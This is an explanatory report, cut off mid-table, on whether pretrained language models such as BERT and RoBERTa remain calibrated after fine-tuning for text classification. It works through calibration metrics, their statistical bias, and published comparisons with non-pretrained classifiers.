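# Does a Pretrained Language Model Stay Calibrated After Fine-Tuning for Text Classification?

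## What fine-tuning does to a language model's probabilities

Text classification assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, e.g. an email to spam or not spam. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) describes how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies reports of workplace injuries and illnesses. The Bureau receives more than 200,000 of these a year, and each one needs codes for the occupation, the type of injury, the part of the body and the event. For example, a cleaner who "slipped on wet floor and fell" while mopping a gym is coded as event 4312, a fall from slipping. Coding by hand was slow, and two experts who coded the same reports agreed only about 70% of the time. In 2021 the Bureau took an open-source language model and trained it further on its own reports.

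Building a text classifier from a pretrained language model takes two stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict missing or next words in a large unlabelled corpus. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of the target task, which are often few because people have to write the labels. The finished classifier outputs a probability for every class, and users often treat the highest one as a measure of how far to trust the answer. How often the classifier picks the correct class does not, alone, show whether they are right to do so.

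### From missing words to classes

Research on this question often uses BERT and RoBERTa. Both are encoders, which are networks that process a whole text at once and turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector. In the smaller versions, this vector is a list of 768 numbers.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT at Google on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, using a task called masked language modelling. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a mask symbol, swaps some for random tokens and leaves the rest of them unchanged. The model has to predict the original token at each picked position. An output layer computes a score for every token in a vocabulary of 30,000, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept this task for RoBERTa but dropped BERT's second task, judging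 whether two passages follow each other. They also trained for longer, on 160 GB of text instead of BERT's 16 GB, with a vocabulary of about 50,000.

Turning a language model into a classifier means replacing the layer that scores words with a new layer that scores classes. BERT puts a special token at the start of every text, and the new layer uses the vector at that position to compute one raw score, or logit, for each class. With three classes, this adds 2,304 randomly initialized weights to about 110 million pretrained ones. Fine-tuning must also change the vector, which Devlin and colleagues note is not a meaningful representation of the sentence beforehand.

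Softmax raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1:

qₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k and qₖ its probability. Suppose the classes are fall, burn and strain, and the logits for one report are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If every logit doubles, to 4, 2 and 0, they become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The predicted class is the same in both cases, and so is the accuracy. Only the confidence has moved.

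Fine-tuning lowers the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class, and in doing so sets the scale of the logits. Doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 if the report describes a fall, but raises it from 1.41 to 2.14 if it describes a burn. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) describes this as jointly optimising the pretrained encoder and the new task layer. Devlin and colleagues needed only three passes over each dataset, but their larger model was sometimes unstable on the small ones, so they had to restart fine-tuning from several random initialisations.

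Minimising log loss is a reasonable way to get good probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that expected log loss is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. But that expectation is over all the texts the classifier might meet, and fine-tuning lowers the loss only on the target dataset.

### Label words in place of a new layer

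A pretrained model can also classify with the output layer it already has. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, rewrite each text so that the answer is a missing word. After a restaurant review, they add "All in all, it was" and a gap, then compare the model's scores for "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great" in that gap, one word for each star rating. A softmax over only those five scores gives the class probabilities. Fine-tuning on log loss can then proceed as before.

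With ten labelled examples and the larger RoBERTa, the standard route scored 21.1% on the five-star task, 25.0% on a four-class news task and 10.1% on a ten-class question task, all at or near chance. Label words averaged 33.8%, 69.5% and 44.0% with no training. By 1,000 examples, the new layer had mostly caught up on these three tasks with Schick and Schütze's full method, which also uses unlabelled texts, but it still trailed by 11 to 12 points on a fourth task, deciding whether one sentence implies another. These figures measure accuracy, not calibration, but they show that a new layer has to learn how to turn a text into class probabilities from the target dataset alone, whereas label words provide a usable mapping before any training.

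Models that generate text can classify in a similar way. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, calculate label probabilities from the model's scores for the next token, using several tokens when one is not enough to identify a label. They put the labelled examples in the prompt and do not change the model's weights, so their results do not measure the effect of fine-tuning.

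### Confidence, calibration and overconfidence

The confidence of a prediction is the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicts, 0.67 in the first version of the injury example. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Guo and colleagues explain it with 100 predictions, each made at confidence 0.8: about 80 of them should be right. In symbols,

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

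A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, either on average or within some range of confidence, and underconfident when its confidence is lower. A model can be well calibrated without being useful. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the example of a spam filter that outputs 0.6 for every message when 60% of messages are spam. The filter is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help separate spam from other messages.

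Researchers can only estimate calibration, because confidence varies continuously and a test set is finite. They group predictions of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, with each group weighted by its size:

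ECE = Σ (predictions in group / all predictions) × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|

Take 100 predictions that fall into two groups:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 5 points |
| 0.70 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 percentage points. Because both groups are overconfident, mean confidence (0.85) is also 9 points above overall accuracy (0.76). If 34 of the 40 less confident predictions had been right, that group's accuracy would be 0.85, which is 15 points above its confidence instead of 15 below. The ECE would still be 9 points, because it counts only the size of each gap, not its direction, but mean confidence (0.85) and overall accuracy (0.88) would differ by only 3 points. The ECE also depends on how the predictions are grouped. He and colleagues use ten groups of equal width.

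### Who relies on the confidence

People usually use a model's confidence by setting a threshold, accepting the predictions above it and having a person review the rest. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that should hand control to a doctor when its confidence is low. In the table above, a manager who accepts every prediction with 0.95 confidence expects 3 errors in 60 predictions but gets 6.

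Slides from the Bureau of Labor Statistics describe how it chose such a threshold for the injury survey before it adopted a pretrained model. Staff tried different values, used the human's code wherever the machine's confidence was below the threshold, and compared the results with a gold standard. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses a version with two thresholds, which accepts cases above the upper one, rejects cases below the lower one and sends the rest to reviewers. Its intended uses include fraud detection, medical triage and content moderation. Commercial services offer something similar. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports that OpenAI sells a service that can return the probability that a condition is true, and that Box, a document-storage company, uses it to route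 business documents and passes lower-confidence cases to reviewers.

Uncertain cases can also go to another model for review. *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (2026) uses a RoBERTa classifier to detect fake reviews and passes those with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 to a larger language model. Fine-tuning the classifier on AI-written spam reduced the number of such texts in this range from 1,463 to 248. This saves a lot of work if the classifier's added confidence is justified, but otherwise its errors on the texts no longer passed on go unchecked.

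A classifier can have a useful confidence threshold without being well calibrated. *Sem-Detect* (2026) presents a classifier that sorts peer reviews into human-written, AI-generated and AI-refined. At a threshold of 0.80, it handles 79% of reviews automatically and gets 94.7% of those right. The paper calls the classifier's confidence well calibrated because it averages 0.91 on correct predictions and 0.72 on incorrect ones. These averages show that confidence tends to be higher when the classifier is right, but either a calibrated classifier or a badly overconfident one could average 0.72 on its wrong answers.

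### Three meanings of "calibration survives"

Pretraining yields probabilities over words, and fine-tuning yields probabilities over classes. On the standard route, a layer that did not exist during pretraining produces the class probabilities. So it is not obvious what could survive, and the claim that calibration survives fine-tuning can mean any of the following:

- the model's probabilities over words stay calibrated after fine-tuning has changed the encoder;
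- the classifier is better calibrated than one trained on the same labels without pretraining;
- the classifier is well calibrated outright, i.e. its confidence is close to its accuracy.

Read most literally, the question is whether the model's word probabilities stay calibrated after fine-tuning. One could test this by putting the original word layer back on the fine-tuned encoder and giving it masked text. He and colleagues found that RoBERTa's word probabilities were fairly well calibrated before fine-tuning. They suspect that whatever makes them so would also help the classifier if fine-tuning did not distort it, but good word probabilities do not establish this causal hypothesis.

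Even with label words, calibrated word probabilities may not give calibrated class probabilities. Suppose the model gives "great" a probability of 0.02 in the gap, "terrible" 0.01, and all other words 0.97. If those two are the only label words, the classifier rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, which gives "great" 0.67. Even if the original probabilities exactly match how often each word fills such a gap in ordinary text, 0.67 may not match how often such reviews are favourable. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) defines a language model's calibration relative to a particular rule for sorting its outputs into categories, so a result under one rule need not hold under another.

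A fine-tuned model can be better calibrated than a classifier that had no pretraining and still be poorly calibrated, or it can be well calibrated but worse than that classifier. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) has an example of each. On HellaSWAG, a hard test of choosing how a described scene continues, a RoBERTa fine-tuned on an easier dataset had an ECE of 11.9 points, which is poor but far better than the 40.4 of the simplest model without pretraining. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, RoBERTa had an ECE of 1.9, which most users would accept, but the same simple model had 1.0.

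Someone setting a threshold needs the classifier's absolute ECE, measured on texts like those it will classify. How low the ECE must be depends on how much harm an unchecked error would do. A low ECE alone does not show what pretraining contributes, since the task may be easy enough for any classifier to handle well. Judging that contribution requires a comparison model with the same labels and, ideally, the same architecture. Desai and Durrett's comparison models were much smaller networks of a different design, so the difference in their results is not due to pretraining alone.

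## How calibration is measured and how far the scores can be trusted

The table in the previous section had only two levels of confidence, so it was obvious how to group the predictions. A real classifier gives nearly every text a different confidence, so whoever measures its ECE has to choose the groups, usually called bins. The same classifier can get quite different scores depending on that choice.

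### Versions of the ECE

Equal-width bins divide the scale from 0 to 1 at fixed points. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2022) uses ten, as do He and colleagues. If a classifier's confidence is above 0.9 on most texts, most of its predictions fall into the top bin and the others are nearly empty. Equal-mass bins avoid this because the predictions are sorted by confidence and divided into groups of the same size. Some papers call ECE computed this way adaptive ECE. *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) uses 100 equal-mass bins.

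Both versions look only at the class the model predicts. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give the example of a diagnostic system that assigns a 50% probability to a benign tumour and 10% to an aggressive cancer. The doctor needs both probabilities to be accurate. Classwise ECE therefore repeats the calculation for every class, comparing the probability the model gives that class with how often that class is the true one, and averages the results.

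Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, computed all three scores for the same models. A three-class RoBERTa classifier had an ECE of 27.8 points with both equal-width and equal-mass bins, and a classwise ECE of 18.6. A ten-class image classifier had an ECE of 5.0 with equal-width bins and 5.7 with equal-mass bins, but a classwise ECE of only 1.1. With ten classes, most of the probabilities and their errors are close to zero, which lowers the classwise average.

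Another version, the ℓ₂ calibration error, squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. For the table in the previous section, it is 10.2 points, compared with an ECE of 9.

### What chance adds on a small test set

ECE counts every gap between a bin's accuracy and its confidence as positive, so chance errors in different bins don't cancel out. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has a confidence of 0.9 on every text. If we test it on 200 texts and split them arbitrarily into ten bins of 20, we expect 18 right answers per bin, but some bins will have 17, a gap of 5 points, or 20, a gap of 10. The expected gap in each bin, calculated exactly from the binomial distribution, is 5.1 points. The classifier's expected ECE is therefore also 5.1 points, even though its true calibration error is zero. With all 200 texts in a single bin, the expected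 ECE would be 1.7 points.

The size of this effect depends on the number of texts in each bin and on the accuracy:

| Texts per bin | Expected ECE, confidence and accuracy 0.9 | Expected ECE, confidence and accuracy 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The right-hand column matters when comparing classifiers with and without pretraining. If both are perfectly calibrated but pretraining has raised accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9, the pretrained classifier will have a lower ECE on average, by 0.7 points with 5,000 test texts in ten bins and by 3.5 points with 200. Using more bins also raises the expected ECE. With 100 equal-mass bins, as Chen and colleagues use, a test set of 2,000 texts leaves only 20 in each bin, and the expected ECE is back up to 5.1 points.

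Papers on fine-tuning often report differences of 1 to 2 points in calibration error between methods. Two perfectly calibrated classifiers with confidence 0.9, tested on separate sets of 200 texts in ten bins, would differ by about 1.5 points on average by chance. With 5,000 texts each, they would differ by about 0.3. A difference of 1 to 2 points can therefore reflect a real difference between methods on the test sets of Xiao and colleagues, which range from about 4,900 to 19,000 texts. For someone who has a small labelled dataset and can spare only 200 texts for testing, it is very weak evidence that one method is better calibrated.

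Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated how often a test would detect miscalibration if it gave false alarms for only 5% of perfectly calibrated models. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500 samples the test could detect only errors above 10 points. They spread the confidences evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the outcomes noisier than those of an accurate classifier, so testing many text classifiers probably takes fewer samples.

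Roelofs and colleagues also found that equal-mass bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width ones. They modelled their simulated outputs on image classifiers, whose confidences vary. With such outputs, equal-width bins put most predictions in the top bin and only a few in each lower one, where the accuracy estimates are poor. This finding is consistent with the example above, where a single bin did best, because every text in that example has the same confidence and merging the bins loses nothing.

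Chance affects the score less when the true calibration error is large. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), the average ECE of a language model on a gender-bias test was 26.3 points in samples of 50 items and 24.0 in samples of 500. The standard deviation across samples fell from 3.8 points to 0.8, partly because every sample was drawn from the same 771 items, so the samples of 500 overlapped heavily.

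Bins can also hide real errors. If half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.92 and accuracy 0.98, and the other half have confidence 0.98 and accuracy 0.92, the bin's averages match, but every prediction in it is off by 6 points. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning never raises the measured calibration error and can lower it. For an image classifier, the measured error was about 2 points with 15 bins, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. But using many bins on a small test set produces apparent errors that do not exist.

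### Debiased estimates and bootstrap intervals

One can estimate how much chance adds and subtract it. The usual correction, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, applies to the squared calibration error:

Σₘ (nₘ / N) × [(accₘ − confₘ)² − accₘ(1 − accₘ) / (nₘ − 1)]

Here N is the number of predictions, nₘ the number in bin m, accₘ the share of those that are right, and confₘ their average confidence. In the example with 20 texts per bin, the squared gap due to chance and the subtracted term both average 0.0045, so the expected result is exactly zero. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the result of a single test can be slightly negative. Kumar and colleagues also prove that, without the correction, the number of test samples needed for a good estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins, while with the correction it grows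 only in proportion to the square root of the number of bins.

The ordinary ECE is harder to correct because it uses absolute values. Kumar and colleagues propose adding simulated noise to each bin's accuracy, measuring how much the ECE rises, and subtracting that rise. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the simulation with a faster direct calculation. Neither method removes all of the bias, because both estimate the effect of adding noise to gaps that chance has already widened. In the example, the correction would remove only about 2.3 of the 5.1 points.

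Roelofs and colleagues instead keep adding equal-mass bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next more confident one. In their simulations of realistic image classifiers, this gave about 30% less bias than the debiased estimate with equal-mass bins, but the debiased estimate was better when the model was perfectly calibrated.

A bootstrap interval shows how much a score would vary with a different test set. Researchers sample texts from the test set, with replacement, until they have a new set of the same size, then recalculate the ECE. They repeat this about 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two methods, they use the same sampled texts for both and record the difference each time. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses this paired version to compare two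 ways of calculating confidence. The interval excluded zero in 11 of 15 comparisons. The other four came from a set of only 466 questions, where the measured differences all had the same sign.

Bootstrapping does not remove the bias. Each resample adds its own noise to the noise already in the test set, so the resampled ECEs tend to be higher than the original. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), which uses bootstrap intervals for a smoothed version of the ECE, warns that they may not even contain the original estimate. Because the measured ECE is almost never exactly zero, an interval for a single classifier that excludes zero is not evidence of miscalibration. The interval also doesn't cover the variation between fine-tuning runs. Measuring that variation requires several seeds, and Xiao and colleagues used six.

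### Log loss and the Brier score

Any classifier that always outputs the overall class frequencies has a true calibration error of zero. Roitman's spam filter, which gives every message a score of 0.6, is one example. Kumar and colleagues describe another, for a set of half cats and half dogs, as "calibrated but not very useful". Log loss and the Brier score, which are calculated without bins, do penalise such classifiers.

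The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label. In its simplest form, it compares each prediction's confidence with 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. When all predictions in a group have the same confidence, the score splits exactly in two:

Brier score = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (confₘ − accₘ)² + Σₘ (nₘ / N) × accₘ(1 − accₘ)

The first sum is the squared calibration error. The second, called refinement, is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew each group's true accuracy. It is low when the classifier separates texts it nearly always gets right from texts it nearly always gets wrong. For the earlier table, with 60 predictions at 0.95 and 40 at 0.70, calibration contributes 0.0105 and refinement 0.153, for a total of 0.1635, so perfect calibration would lower the score by only 6%.

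Compare the constant spam filter with one that always has confidence 0.99 in its answer and is right 95% of the time:

| | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6, right 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.67 |
| Always 0.99, right 95% | 4 | 0.049 | 0.24 |

The useless filter does better on ECE, and the good one does better on the other two scores. Like log loss, the Brier score has its lowest expected value only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong answer given with confidence 0.9999 has a log loss of 9.2, while this form of the Brier score is never more than 1. A few such answers can therefore dominate the log loss of an otherwise good classifier.

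A lower log loss or Brier score after pretraining may come entirely from higher accuracy, so it does not show that pretraining improved calibration.

### Selective prediction and ranking

In selective prediction, the classifier answers texts above a confidence threshold and passes the rest to a person. It is scored by its accuracy at a given share of answered texts. In the earlier table, accuracy is 76% on all 100 predictions and 90% on the 60 most confident. Only the order of the confidences matters, so changing 0.95 to 0.80 would change the ECE but not which texts the classifier answers. A badly calibrated model can therefore still do selective prediction well, provided that someone sets the threshold using labelled examples rather than taking the confidence at face value.

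Ranking measures summarise the order in a single number. Xiao and colleagues use the reversed pair proportion, which is the number of pairs in which a wrong prediction has higher confidence than a right one, divided by N², where N is the number of predictions. In the table, 22 right predictions have confidence 0.70 and 6 wrong ones have 0.95. This gives 22 × 6 = 132 reversed pairs, and dividing by 100² gives a proportion of 0.013.

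Lower scores are supposed to be better, but the constant spam filter gets a perfect zero because ties do not count as reversed. The measure also tends to fall as accuracy rises, because there are fewer wrong predictions to form pairs. The area under the ROC curve, which is more common, avoids both problems. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant filter gets 0.5, the same as guessing, and the classifier in the table gets 0.73.

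### Confidence on wrong predictions

A classifier's high-confidence errors are the most likely to pass a threshold unnoticed. Chen and colleagues therefore report the average confidence on wrong predictions, which they found rose throughout fine-tuning. They also report how far the average confidence on correct predictions falls below 1. They expect a calibrated model to score low on both measures.

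A calibrated classifier can still be confident when it is wrong. A perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidence is always 0.9 is wrong 10% of the time, and its confidence on each of those errors is 0.9. If further training turned a calibrated classifier that is always at 0.8 into a calibrated one that is always at 0.9, the number of errors would halve, but the average confidence on them would rise. A calibrated classifier with half its predictions at 0.99 and half at 0.6 averages only 0.61 on its errors, because nearly all of them come from the less confident half. Average confidence on errors therefore depends heavily on how well the model separates easy texts from hard ones.

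A classifier's average confidence on its errors can be high even when it is calibrated, so it is fairer to compare that average with the value expected under calibration. The expected value is about Σc(1 − c) / Σ(1 − c), where c is the confidence of each prediction. For the earlier table it is 0.75, and the actual average is 0.76. Yet the classifier is clearly overconfident, because it makes 24 errors when 15 would be expected from its confidences. An average close to the expected value therefore does not rule out miscalibration.

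### Low ECE and shortcut cues

Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, argue that a low ECE can be misleading because a fine-tuned classifier may be right for poor reasons. They fine-tuned five pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight datasets. They identified the three words that contributed most to each prediction, and counted the prediction as shortcut-cued if those words were among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted class in the data. On the news-topic dataset AG News, 92% to 97% of predictions were shortcut-cued, yet all five models had an ECE of about 1 point. More generally, they report that models with lower ECE tended to rely more on shortcuts.

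This definition is broad enough to cover both an exclamation mark taken as a sign of a positive review and the word "awesome", which is a good reason to call a review positive. The study is also correlational, and some of its ECE values look wrong. On SST-2, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, the ECEs are 44 to 47 points, although other figures in the paper imply F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, of about 0.90 to 0.95. With two classes, confidence cannot be below 0.5, so ECEs that high would require nearly all the correct answers to have confidence close to 0.5. The calculation may have used the probability of the positive class even when the model predicted the negative one. A correct "negative" with a positive-class probability of 0.02 would then count as a gap of almost 100 points. If so, the ECEs on the other two-class datasets are also doubtful, and so is much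 of the reported correlation.

The AG News result does not depend on this. A cue that works in both the training and test texts will produce accurate and well-calibrated predictions on the test texts, but the ECE cannot show whether the cue will keep working elsewhere. Testing that requires texts from another source, which Bihani and Rayz did not use.

### When annotators disagree

All these scores need a true label for each text. When annotators disagree, the usual solution is to take the majority vote. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that the ECE can then be high even when a model's probabilities match human opinion. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators say that one sentence implies another, and a model gives this answer a probability of 0.6. The model matches the annotators exactly, but the majority label always counts its answer as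 right. A group of such predictions therefore has an accuracy of 100%, which is 40 points above the model's confidence.

Baan and colleagues tested expected calibration error (ECE) on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed, with 100 new labels for each pair. An oracle that outputs the exact human label frequencies had an ECE of 25 points, worse than the 14 points of a fine-tuned RoBERTa that was right on only 74% of pairs. Temperature scaling, which softens a model's probabilities by dividing all its logits by one number, reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 3. Baan and colleagues propose measuring the total variation distance for each text, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the human frequencies. By this measure the oracle scores zero, and temperature scaling improved RoBERTa only from 0.26 to 0.22.

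Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, object that this makes the share of annotators who chose a label its correct probability by definition. If a question has a right answer and annotators make mistakes independently, an answer chosen by 60 out of 100 is almost certainly right, so 0.6 is far too low a probability for it. The objection works for questions of fact, but less well for ChaosNLI, where Baan and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects real differences in interpretation. In the later *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) distinguish the chance that the model is wrong from the variation in human labels. They think users need both, and that one set of probabilities cannot properly represent the two at once.

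Tao and colleagues still use the ECE, but they replace each text's label with one annotator's answer, drawn at random, and average the ECE over 100 such draws. A model whose probabilities match how often annotators chose each label is then calibrated, apart from chance error. This is like a user comparing the model with one person's judgement. The problem is probably smaller for datasets with a single annotator per text, since each label is already one such draw.

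*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) states what each ECE it reports is measured against, such as an individual human's label or the human majority's. Doing the same would be useful for the injury reports at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, where two experts agreed only about 70% of the time. A confidence that matches how often one expert would choose the same code will be too low as an estimate of how often a panel's majority would choose it, so a threshold that suits one purpose may not suit the other.

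## Comparisons of classifiers with and without pretraining

When BERT appeared in 2018, most of what researchers knew about the calibration of neural networks came from image classification. They had found that large modern networks were overconfident, and soon afterwards they found evidence that pretraining helped. BERT was both large and pretrained, so its calibration was hard to predict.

### Evidence from images

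Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5 points, compared with 4.9 for LeNet. ECE also rose when they made networks deeper or wider, added batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network and speeds up training), or reduced weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They did not claim that these factors caused the increase.

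Their explanation is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower the log loss by becoming more confident, and a larger network can lower it further. On new images, accuracy doesn't rise as much as confidence. Late in the training of one ResNet, the predicted probabilities for test images got worse, as measured by log loss, while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

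Guo and colleagues also tested four text tasks, none with a pretrained language model. The ECE was 0.9 points on one set of news articles and between 6.6 and 8.0 on the other three tasks. They did use pretraining for two image networks. Both were ResNets trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, then fine-tuned, one to recognise 200 species of bird and the other 196 types of car. Their ECEs were 9.2 and 4.3 respectively. The bird dataset had only 5,994 training images, or about 30 per species, so this is an early case of a pretrained model that was badly calibrated after fine-tuning on a small dataset. Without a network trained from scratch on the same birds, we can't tell whether pretraining helped.

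Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, made the direct comparison, again only on images. They trained one network design with and without pretraining on a low-resolution version of ImageNet, and measured ECE with 100 predictions in each bin:

| Dataset | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.3 | 2.5 |
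| Tiny ImageNet | 7.0 | 2.9 |

These are large improvements, but the training schedules differed. The networks without pretraining trained for 100 epochs (passes over the dataset), while the pretrained ones were fine-tuned for only 10 or 20. If Guo and colleagues' explanation is right, stopping early would limit overconfidence by itself. Pretraining makes such a short schedule sufficient, so anyone using the model still benefits. But the comparison doesn't show that pretrained features lead to better probabilities under the same schedule.

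Later image studies suggest that the details of pretraining matter more when the test images differ from the training images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) varied the amount of pretraining data and the number of pretraining steps separately, then fine-tuned every network on ImageNet. The amount of data had little consistent effect on calibration, while longer pretraining improved accuracy but slightly worsened calibration. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (Naganuma, Hataya and Mitliagkas, 2023) tested 100 pretrained models on four datasets with shifted test images and found that larger models and larger pretraining datasets improved calibration. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) also found that fine-tuned pretrained models were better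 calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and a separate check on model size indicated that the pretraining was responsible.

### BERT and RoBERTa against smaller networks

Desai and Durrett ran the best-known comparison on text. Their two models without language-model pretraining were Decomposable Attention (DA), with 382,000 parameters, and ESIM, with 4 million. BERT and RoBERTa had about 110 million each. Every model trained on one dataset and then faced two test sets, one from the same source and one from elsewhere:

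- SNLI asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. MNLI asks the same about text from several other genres.
- QQP asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. TwitterPPDB asks this about two tweets.
- SWAG asks which of four continuations fits a described scene. HellaSWAG is the harder version, built to exploit the weaknesses of pretrained models.

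The table gives the ECE in points, with accuracy in brackets. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | DA | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 1.02 (85%) | 1.33 (88%) | 2.54 (90%) | 1.93 (91%) |
| SNLI | MNLI | 8.79 (57%) | 12.78 (61%) | 7.03 (74%) | 3.62 (79%) |
| QQP | QQP | 3.37 (86%) | 3.65 (88%) | 2.71 (90%) | 2.33 (91%) |
| QQP | TwitterPPDB | 9.79 (83%) | 8.38 (84%) | 8.51 (88%) | 9.55 (87%) |
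| SWAG | SWAG | 5.98 (47%) | 7.01 (52%) | 2.49 (79%) | 1.76 (82%) |
| SWAG | HellaSWAG | 40.37 (32%) | 19.57 (32%) | 12.62 (34%) | 11.93 (42%) |

Both pretrained models had an in-domain ECE below 3 points on every task, before any correction such as temperature scaling. This is the main evidence for the view that pretrained models stay calibrated after fine-tuning, although Chen and colleagues dispute that view because of how confident such models are when they are wrong. On QQP and SWAG, the pretrained models had the lowest ECEs despite having by far the most parameters, whereas Guo and colleagues found that larger image networks were less well calibrated.

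How much pretraining helps calibration depends on the task. On SNLI, both small networks were better calibrated than both pretrained models. RoBERTa's calibration error was 0.9 points higher than that of DA, one of the small networks, which is about three times the difference that chance would typically produce with a test set of this size. On QQP, the pretrained models' error was about a point lower than the small networks'. On SWAG it was 3.5 to 5 points lower, but this was also the task where the small networks got only about half the answers right.

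Desai and Durrett conclude that pretrained models are significantly better calibrated out-of-domain. That is true on MNLI and HellaSWAG, but on TwitterPPDB, ESIM had the lowest ECE of the four models. All four had ECEs between 8 and 10 points there, even though they classified 83% to 88% of pairs correctly. Someone who fine-tuned RoBERTa on Quora questions and used it on tweets would get high accuracy, but its confidence would be off by almost 10 points on average, and they could not tell this from the in-domain ECE of 2.3.

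Some of these numbers are less stable than expected from five runs. Desai and Durrett made their test sets by splitting each dataset's development set in half, and they also report results for BERT and RoBERTa on the other half. BERT's ECE on QQP is 4.68 on that half, worse than both small networks' test results. Each half has over 20,000 pairs, so the choice of pairs alone can't explain a 2-point difference, but variation between training runs may. The halves differ much more on HellaSWAG. RoBERTa's accuracy was 42% on the test half and 59% on the other, and its ECE was 11.9 on the test half and 5.7 on the other. BERT's ECE was 12.6 on the test half and 2.2 on the other. Accuracy on two random halves of 5,000 examples would normally differ by about 1 point, so either the halves contain different kinds of example or the figures come from quite different runs. The advantage of pretraining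 on HellaSWAG is probably real, given that DA's ECE was 40, but its size is very uncertain.

All three training sets are also large, with 549,368 examples for SNLI, 363,871 for QQP and 73,547 for SWAG, so the results provide little evidence about a classifier fine-tuned on a few hundred labelled texts.

### Model size

RoBERTa and BERT are so much larger than DA and ESIM that size might explain the differences. In *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, Dan and Roth (2021) fine-tuned five versions of BERT, from Tiny (4 million parameters) to Base (110 million), with the same pretraining data and type of architecture. The ECEs below are averages over five runs. SST-2 contains film reviews, and an arrow means the model was trained on one dataset and tested on another.

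| Model | Layers | SNLI | QQP | SST-2 | SNLI → MNLI | QQP → TwitterPPDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 19.6 | 8.9 |
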